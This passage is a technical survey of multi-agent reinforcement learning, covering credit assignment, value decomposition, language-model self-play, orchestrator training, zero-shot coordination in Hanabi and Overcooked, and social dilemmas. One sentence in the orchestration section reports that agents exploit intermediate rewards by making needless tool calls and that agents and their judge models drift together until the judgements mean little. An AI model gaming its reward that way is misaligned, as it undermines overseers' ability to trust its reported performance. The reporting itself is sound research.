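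In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues generalised the idea to games too large for tables, under the name *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. It works as follows:

1. Start with a small population of policies for each player.
2. Play them against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve that table for a mixture over each player's population, for instance its Nash equilibrium.
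4. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each player that does as well as possible against the opponent's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the populations and repeat, until they no longer gain anything.

If the population in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock alone, the first new policy is paper. Paper beats rock, so the solution to the two-policy table is to play only paper, and the next new policy is scissors. The equilibrium of the full table plays each policy one third of the time, and the process stops because no reply gains anything against that mixture. The methods differ in the mixture they choose in step 3. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives simple self-play, and weighting all past policies equally gives a form of fictitious play.

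DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, used a related scheme. It began by imitating human games, then trained in a league that kept frozen copies of earlier agents. The main agents played most often against the opponents they struggled to beat, while "exploiter" agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

Poker programs mostly used another method, *counterfactual regret minimisation*. At each decision point, the program keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual play, and it favours actions with high totals. Its average policy approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Libratus used this method to beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Pluribus then beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, although the theory offers no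 such guarantee for that game.

A neural network trained by self-play only approximates an equilibrium, and its training opponents may never reach the situations where the approximation is poor. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2022 with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games, although human amateurs could beat the adversary.

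### Who earned the team's reward?

In a team game, the difficulty comes from credit assignment (working out what each agent contributed) rather than from opponents. If two warehouse robots both receive a reward of 10 when a parcel arrives, but one carried it while the other stood in the way, learning reinforces both behaviours. According to Du and colleagues, this can make some agents "lazy", because they are rewarded for their team-mates' work. Agents also find it hard to tell a team-mate's exploration from randomness in the environment.

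The standard approach is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Many such methods train a *critic*, a network that estimates returns, alongside the policies. The critic can use information from all the agents because they don't need it after training. Du and colleagues note that, without a simulator, most practical applications have no central controller to gather all this information.

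A small game makes the differences between methods visible. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the reward shown.

| Team game | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Row plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

With a partner who chooses at random, A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 on average, while B and C earn −12/3 = −4. Both agents therefore settle for a payoff of 0, just as Claus and Boutilier's agents settled for the safe action in the penalty game. Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*, where an action looks bad because it does badly with most of the partner's possible actions. If the partner plays A with probability p, A earns 20p − 12 and the alternatives earn −12p, so A is better only when p exceeds 3/8. Agents that start by choosing evenly among the three actions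 play A with probability 1/3, just below that threshold.

### Value decomposition

One family of methods learns a value for the whole team by combining individual values from each agent. With ten agents and five actions each, this takes 50 individual values in a given state instead of nearly ten million joint ones. The method works only if the joint action with the highest team value is the one that results when each agent picks its own highest-valued action. This requirement is called the *individual-global-max* (IGM) condition.

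Value-decomposition networks (VDN), published by Peter Sunehag and colleagues in 2018, meet the condition by adding the individual values:

Q_tot(**τ**, **a**) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ)

Here τᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far. Training compares only the sum with the team's reward, and the individual values adjust to fit. *QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the individual values, on one condition:

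∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Under this condition, raising one agent's value can never lower the team's, so each agent can still choose for itself. QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. The network can also use the full state during training.

Suppose two robots earn 10 if both push a crate and nothing otherwise. QMIX can represent this exactly, for instance by multiplying the two individual values. If all four combinations are equally common, VDN's closest fit is 7.5 when both push, 2.5 when one does and −2.5 when neither does. The robots would still push, but the error in the 7.5 estimate would carry back into the values of earlier states, just as values passed back along the corridor in Q-learning. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of QMIX, tested this on random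 payoff tables for two to four agents, where the best entry was always 10. QMIX estimated that maximum significantly more accurately than VDN.

QMIX cannot represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The 3 by 3 game is one, because A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies a close variant, finds QMIX's ideal fit by taking each possible ranking of the actions, computing the best table for it and comparing the errors. Doing the same here, with all nine joint actions equally common, gives these values:

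| Fit | Both play A | One plays A | Neither plays A | Joint choice earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 8 | −12 | 0 | 8 |
| VDN | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 | 0 |
| QMIX, A ranked last | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| QMIX, A ranked first | 8 | −6 | −6 | 8 |

VDN has a single best fit, which ranks the best joint action last. QMIX has two candidate fits, one with the correct ranking and one with the wrong one. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) uses this game to show QMIX choosing wrongly, with −12 in the corner where 8 belongs. A least-squares fit with the wrong ranking gives −8 there, and its total squared error is 320, compared with 288 for the correct ranking. QMIX can therefore represent the right choice but has trouble learning it. Early in training, A averages −5.33 and the other actions average −4, so each agent ranks A last, and small adjustments from there lead to the wrong fit. *Weighted QMIX* addresses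 this by giving better joint actions more weight in the fit.

Another solution is to drop the requirement that the individual values reproduce the rewards. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) trains an unrestricted network for the joint values, along with individual values that only have to give the same best joint action. When every agent sees the full state, the sum of the individual values must equal the true joint value at the chosen joint action and be at least as high as the true value everywhere else. In the 3 by 3 game, values of 4 for A and 0 for B and C satisfy this. They add up to 8 when both agents play A, to 4 where the true value is −12, and to 0 where the true value is 0. QTRAN found the best joint action in this kind of game when VDN and QMIX did not. It has not replaced them in general, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024)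 reports that newer methods often outperform it.

More recent work suggests that QMIX may not need its restriction. A mixing network without it can fit all nine rewards perfectly and still give A the lowest individual value, which leads the agents to choose the wrong actions. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Monotonicity* that such solutions are unstable if the agents mostly follow their current values as they explore. Even a tiny disturbance moves learning away from them, and learning is drawn only to solutions that meet the IGM condition. If the agents explore uniformly at random, learning does not favour the right solutions over the wrong ones. In the paper's experiments, the unrestricted version reliably found the best joint action in matrix games and outperformed monotonic methods on larger benchmarks. The proof covers games with a single state and a unique best joint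 action, and it assumes a network flexible enough to fit the rewards exactly.

### Policies with a central critic

Policy-gradient methods keep the critic and the policies separate, so the critic need not be split into individual values. *Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients* (COMA), from Jakob Foerster and colleagues in 2018, addresses credit assignment by comparing what an agent did with what it might have done while everyone else's actions stayed the same:

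Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ ∣ τᵢ) Q(s, (a′ᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ))

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, and **a**₋ᵢ stands for the actions of the other agents. The second term, the *counterfactual baseline*, is the expected return if agent i resampled its action from its own policy. A robot that stood idle while its partner delivered the parcel gets a score near zero if no other action would have changed the outcome.

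COMA's critic can store all nine rewards of the 3 by 3 game exactly, including the 8, but agents that start by choosing each action with equal probability still drift away from that reward. After COMA subtracts its baseline, choosing A scores 8 − (−5.33) = 13.33 when the partner plays A and −12 − (−4) = −8 when the partner plays B or C. Averaged over the partner's three actions, A scores −0.89, while B and C each score 0.44. The baseline removes noise from the partner's choices but does not change the average direction of learning.

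*Multi-agent PPO*, or MAPPO, is a plainer method. It extends proximal policy optimisation, a widely used single-agent algorithm, by giving it a central critic. The agents normally share one policy network, and each feeds it its own observations. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it did than the critic expected. The algorithm maximises the average of

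min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, an action that did well and had probability 0.30 brings no further benefit once its probability passes 0.36. In a team, small steps also limit non-stationarity. In 2022 Chao Yu and colleagues found that this simple method often matched or beat more specialised ones on four popular benchmarks. In the 3 by 3 game it has the same weakness as COMA, since an unclipped step from even odds also follows the averages.

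### Language models in self-play

Researchers have since applied both traditions to large language models. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. A single network plays both sides, and a prompt assigns its role. Each turn it writes some reasoning and then a move, and it receives a reward only when the game ends.

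The same network therefore learns to play both sides, one of which may have a built-in advantage. To correct for this, Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the return for each role in each game and subtract this baseline from the result. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averaged 0.4 and the second −0.4, a draw would count as worse than average for the first player and better than average for the second. Without these baselines, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

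The experimenters measured success by the average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning that were not used in training. For comparison, they also trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
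| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play also raised reasoning scores more than training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model trained against the fixed opponent went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent. In self-play, the model's win rate against a slightly older copy of itself stayed near 50 per cent throughout, because the opponent improved too.

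Only base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, made large gains. The two models with more prior training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Before this training, the base model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and poker than a player choosing moves at random, which suggests that part of its improvement came from learning to give usable answers. The tests also don't measure how close the trained players came to equilibrium, so they provide little evidence about the guarantee that makes zero-sum self-play attractive in theory.

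### Language-model teams

Teams of language-model agents often have an *orchestrator*, which divides up a task, and *subagents*, which carry out the parts. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of training an orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, which treats their answers as observations. This avoids non-stationarity, and the designers don't have to decide which subagent deserves credit for a correct answer.

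The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards creating subagents, because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. The last term rewards the quality of the result. The weights on the first two terms shrink to zero during training, so eventually only the quality of the result counts.

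Training also limits *critical steps*, which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each stage. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest job in half reduces the count to 16, but adding idle subagents doesn't reduce it.

| Test | One agent | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard questions that need web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
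| WideSearch (gathering many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. These figures compare a team with a single agent, so they do not isolate the effect of training the orchestrator. Much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from splitting the material among several agents' memories, since a single agent scored 74.9 with a method for managing its overfull memory. Critical steps measure only elapsed time, and a swarm can save time while doing more work in total.

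Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for the next version, describes the same frozen subagents and trained orchestrator. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator, and rewards it for performance, low cost and well-formed plans. During training, it tries alternatives at the orchestrator's decisions and compares the results, much as COMA compares an action with its alternatives. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) uses no orchestrator. Three separately trained copies of a small model, one to search, one to open pages and one to find text in them, bid for control of each step.

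Training all the members at once brings back old problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 works and found the lazy agent again, as a subagent that contributes little but shares the team's reward. Some methods respond by estimating each agent's marginal contribution. Only one work explicitly estimated the contribution of a single message, and none trained the decision of when to stop. Rewarding intermediate steps gives a stronger training signal but also gives agents more ways to exploit the reward. Agents rewarded for each tool call make needless calls, and agents and the models that judge them can drift together until the judgements are nearly meaningless.

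Longer runs make credit assignment even harder. If a whole run is judged only as a success or a failure, every decision in it receives the same credit, which reveals less about each decision as the number of decisions grows. Most of the academic methods Zhang reviewed train on runs of 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot reports up to 1,500 steps for K2.5 and 4,000 for K2.6. Zhang therefore suspects that academic results overstate how well credit assignment works at the scale of deployed systems. Public documents on two deployed systems, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, describe agents working in parallel but do not disclose whether the agents learned to coordinate through reinforcement learning.

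## Can agents coordinate with partners they have never met?

Most of the team methods described so far train agents together and then test them with the same team-mates. A household robot or a driverless car will have to work with people and machines it never trained with. This is difficult even when everyone wants the same result, because there may be several good ways to achieve it and the partners must all pick the same one.

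Researchers have posed the problem in two main forms. In *ad hoc teamwork*, which Peter Stone and colleagues described in 2010, an agent joins team-mates it has never seen, with no agreement beforehand. The team-mates can be of any kind, and the agent can usually learn about them as they work. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second form, *zero-shot coordination*, in which several designers separately build agents for games they do not know in advance. The designers may agree on a general learning rule but on nothing about a particular game, and their agents then play together without further training. An agent therefore only needs to coordinate with others that follow the same rule. Researchers usually test this through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of one algorithm, where the runs differ only in their random seed.

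The definition of ad hoc teamwork allows each agent to have its own reward. But according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of existing work gives the whole team one shared reward, which leaves out the problem of generalising to partners whose interests conflict.

### Why self-play produces arbitrary conventions

The guarantee that self-play agents have in two-player zero-sum games does not extend to team games. Suppose two copies of a robot learn to pass each other in a corridor. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. Early in training, both choices work equally often. Once chance makes one of them slightly more common, say left, it becomes the better reply, and learning reinforces it until both copies always keep left and neither gains by switching to right. Another training run may settle on right,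 and robots from the two runs will then collide every time they meet, although each passes its own copies safely.

A partner's mistakes in a team game also do more damage than an opponent's mistakes in a zero-sum game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, point out that an opponent's mistakes can only raise the agent's payoff above what it planned for. In their example of a team game, an agent aims for an outcome worth 8 because it expects its partner to play perfectly. When the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst payoff available.

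### The lever game and other-play

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They get a reward only if they pull the same lever. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Two copies of an agent trained together settle on one of the nine because it pays more. Agents from separate training runs usually settle on different levers, so they match about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would earn 0.9 every time if both pulled the 0.9 lever, which a stranger can identify from the payoffs alone. Nothing in the rules distinguishes the other nine from one another.

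The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, *other-play*, stops agents from relying on distinctions that the rules do not make. It starts from the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves every reward and probability unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

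J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

with every symmetry equally likely. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability x then scores 0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9. This is 0.11 at x = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at x = 1. In an experiment with 30 seeds, other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs.

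Other-play requires the designer to supply the game's symmetries, which may be hard to find in a complicated game. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) replaced Hu and colleagues' informal proof of optimality with a formal definition of the problem, and showed that incompatible policies can tie for the best other-play score, so agents that follow the rule correctly can still fail to coordinate. Other-play also discards clues that people use. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same landmark because it is famous, but other-play treats fame as a label, which it is designed to ignore.

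### Early results in Hanabi, 2019 to 2021

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards of each of five colours in order, for at most 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. A hint can carry a second meaning by convention, for instance that the partner should play their newest card. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, argued that a high self-play score has little value if team-mates have to copy the policy exactly.

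Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using different seeds and network designs. They started from SAD, which was then the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. For other-play, they used the 120 ways of reordering the colours as the symmetries. They also trained some agents on an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
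|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one failed pairing of SAD agents, a player hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play removed codes that depend on a particular colour, but some other codes remained. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are shuffled.

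Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. A more direct approach is to train an agent with models of human decisions. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that an agent trained this way averaged 16.5 points with 21 people in a 2021 contest at Johns Hopkins University, about 4 points more than the previous best.

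### Early results in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study coordination with people. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and both receive 20 points. The game's five kitchens pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, for example, the cooks block each other unless both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise.

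The experimenters recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained networks to copy the players' moves. They then trained an agent with one of these models as its partner, and compared it with agents trained by self-play or in a population of other agents. Sixty people each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. Teams with the agent trained alongside a human model scored higher in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. The self-play agents were inflexible. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

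Collecting human games is expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that a varied set of artificial partners could do better. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and keep three snapshots of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. Freeze all 96 snapshots and train a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from them at random.

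Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and partners from different snapshots have different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. In one trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup on average. People also preferred that agent to every alternative, though only narrowly to the one trained on human data.

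Including less skilled partners in training mattered most. When paired with a model of human play, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries a game, compared with only 4.7 when it had trained solely with fully trained partners. Increasing the number of training partners from 4 to 32 raised the average from 8.4 to 10.6, but a further increase to 128 added almost nothing.

A population of good players may still not reflect what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and tries to cook tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Another approach trains partners to follow different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tested four agents, and in Coordination Ring only the agent trained this way beat the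 average score of people paired with an expert human.

### How much of this was coordination?

An agent may fail to coordinate with a new partner because the two follow incompatible conventions, or because the partner leads it into situations it has never seen. The second problem is called poor *state coverage*, and it affects single agents too. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, separate these causes with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Each button lights an even-numbered bulb for one animal and an odd-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always work out the animal from the bulb. Separately trained agents still fail when paired, even though they need no convention, because each Bob has learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit.

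To find out which problem Overcooked posed, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play in each kitchen. They then trained ten more that began each episode in a situation taken from games between different agents from the first ten. The new agents still trained only with copies of themselves.

| Kitchen | Self-play: own copy | Self-play: cross-play | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: cross-play |
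|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had never posed a coordination problem. In Forced Coordination, wider experience closed nearly all of the gap between agents' scores with copies of themselves and their cross-play scores. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence is weaker for Coordination Ring, where the gap fell only from 118 points to 71.

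Some of the earlier gains may therefore reflect broader experience more than any skill at interpreting a partner's behaviour. In fictitious co-play, for instance, half-trained partners reach many unusual situations, which could explain much of their value. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation for their own results and thought it unlikely. One reason was that population training and planning, which should cope better with unfamiliar situations, showed the same weakness with partners.

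High cross-play scores in Hanabi can also mislead, because separate runs of one algorithm can evidently agree on a way of playing that nobody else uses. The self-play agent that averaged 9.15 with people had scored 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an agent trained by self-play with a strong incentive to keep its choices random scored 24.43 in cross-play between seeds but 11.64 with bots trained on records of human games.

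Cross-play between seeds is more informative about agents built to the same specification. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*) varied the implementation details of other-play, as separate engineering teams might, and found that cross-play between seeds was a reasonable guide to the results.

The revised benchmark, OvercookedV2, makes coordination necessary by hiding information. Cooks see only part of the kitchen, and some cannot see which recipe to make. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the informed cook can give up points to reveal the recipe. In the Test-Time kitchens, the cooks must work out a code during the game, using feedback on whether each delivery was right. In the Demo Cook kitchens, one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other uses. Self-play, varied starting states, other-play and fictitious co-play all did badly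 in cross-play. Wrong deliveries lose points, and in the simpler Test-Time kitchen self-play agents scored 145 with their own copies but −81 with others. The best cross-play score in that kitchen was 6, from fictitious co-play.

### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

If unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble, agents might cope better with new partners after training in many different environments. Carroll and colleagues had suggested this experiment, and Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) carried it out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained agents in them by ordinary self-play, leaving out the five original kitchens. In cross-play on those five, the agents outperformed methods that had trained there. On 100 new kitchens, fictitious co-play scored zero,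 as did E3T, a strong method that adds randomness to the training partner.

Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents in two of the original kitchens. People scored higher with the agent trained in many kitchens than with fictitious co-play, but lower than with E3T, which had been trained in those kitchens. They still rated the agent trained in many kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than the alternatives, and it bumped into them less often.

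Training in varied environments does not prepare agents for new partners when they must still choose between conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a foraging game where two agents receive a reward only when both stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they received about half as much reward as agents trained first with varied positions and then with a frozen population of varied partners. This combined method also scored highest when agents played Overcooked with 73 people. Part of its advantage came from an extra task, predicting the next state of the game, which an agent can do well only if it anticipates its partner's actions.

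Other recent work looks for less demanding or more realistic ways to vary training partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, train agents in virtual versions of an environment with certain states blocked, which exposes them to many kinds of imperfect partner, and report better performance with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives artificial partners limits on perception and movement taken from human physiology. Agents trained with these partners matched the strongest alternatives in cross-play and performed just as well when the experimenters changed how they generated the test partners, whereas fictitious co-play got worse. The agents have not yet been tested with people. No method is best overall. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared ad hoc teamwork algorithms using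 equal amounts of computation in Hanabi, Overcooked and a foraging game, and none was consistently best.

### Language models as partners

Language models that have never met share a great deal of knowledge, but they can still disagree about what is obvious. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on nine small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for Bob, who then guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. If they had already agreed what the light meant, they could use it to earn 10 points. Without an agreement, a guess based on the light averages zero, so strangers should remove the wall for a guaranteed 5 points.

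Gemini 3 Pro treated any code as arbitrary, then settled on "light on means cat" as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "light on means dog" as the natural reading. When the experimenters told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5 per cent of games, down from 75 per cent, but the copies still did not agree on a code. Two much smaller models usually took the safe option. More capable models and longer reasoning sometimes improved results and sometimes worsened them.

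Words also gave the models new ways to fail to coordinate. In a variant of the lever game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest and another had a big red arrow beside it. Either rule would have worked if every model had used it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

Hayler and colleagues tried a remedy similar to other-play, but expressed as a written instruction. Their prompt told the models to avoid any action that depends on a convention when an equivalent convention could replace it. This lowered the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. However, in games where the models needed to develop a code as they played, the instruction made them too cautious, and they kept to the safe option.

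Chirra and colleagues got much better results by giving newer models time to experiment. Each model had up to two hours to write a program that plays the game, test it with a copy of itself and revise it. The stated aim was to work well with programs from other sessions. The finished program played without calling the model. The table compares the programs' average cross-play scores in OvercookedV2 with those of the best of the four earlier methods that Gessler and colleagues had tested.

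| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |

Programs by different models also worked well together. The Grounded Coordination kitchens are longer versions of the cat-and-dog problem, so these agents overcame much the same difficulty that the models in Hayler and colleagues' tests had failed to overcome. Newer models and the chance to revise both seem to have helped, since weaker models scored lower and repeated revision was important for consistently high scores. The stated aim also mattered, because when Chirra and colleagues asked instead for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs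 with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

The models' training data may have included descriptions of these kitchens. Both Claude models could name all six, but GPT-6 Astra could name none and still beat every earlier method. The programs also remained compatible in two new kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the results, though shared knowledge probably helps separate sessions make the same choices, as it does for people.

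People sometimes agree on conventions before they play, but earlier methods had no easy way to use a written agreement. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a description of conventions that many Hanabi players use, then paired the resulting programs with a bot that follows them. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 20.25 with the bot, compared with 14.87 without the description and less than 6 for the earlier methods tested. In ordinary self-play, the programs stayed around 3 points behind the best neural networks. A hybrid made up most of that difference by using self-play to train a neural network that was also rewarded for matching the program's moves. It scored about 24 with its own copies and about 22 with the bot, slightly more than the bot scores with itself. All of these Hanabi partners were bots, so the experiment did not test how well the agents play with people.

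## Why do selfish learners fail in social dilemmas, and what changes the outcome?

Partners in Hanabi and Overcooked receive the same reward, so they fail only when they misunderstand each other or play badly. Agents with separate rewards can end up in mutual defection even when they understand each other perfectly, as two learners in the prisoner's dilemma do. Since 2017, researchers have recreated this problem in simple video games with up to a dozen players and tried many ways to change the outcome.

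### From single moves to policies

Cooperation is a single move in a payoff table, but in a fishery it is a way of behaving over many seasons, and crews can cooperate to different degrees. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore applied the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies.

They start from the four payoffs of a two-player table. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P is the payoff for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). The table is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

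1. R > P, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S, so a player prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns to exploit each other.
4. T > R (*greed*), or P > S (*fear*), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken differ in which of two pressures, greed and fear, they put on players. The chicken table given earlier narrowly fails the third condition, because 2 × 2 equals 3 + 1. The version Leibo and colleagues use meets it, because each driver gets 3 when both swerve, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 4.

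To apply the test to a Markov game, the researcher picks two separate sets of policies, usually by measuring some behaviour and setting a threshold for each set. Policies from the two sets then play whole episodes together, and their average returns give R, P, S and T. If these meet the four conditions, the game is a *sequential social dilemma*. For larger groups, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the table with two curves, which show what a cooperator and a defector earn for each number of other cooperators.

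### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Gathering*, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Removing a player earns no direct reward but leaves all the apples to the shooter. Leibo and colleagues trained independent Q-learners with neural networks for 40 million steps under many settings. The agents became aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less so when apples were plentiful.

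Most of the settings that met the four conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. Players had a reason to be aggressive out of greed, because they had the chance to take all the apples. They also had a reason to be aggressive out of fear, because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players remove each other by turns and so each get some.

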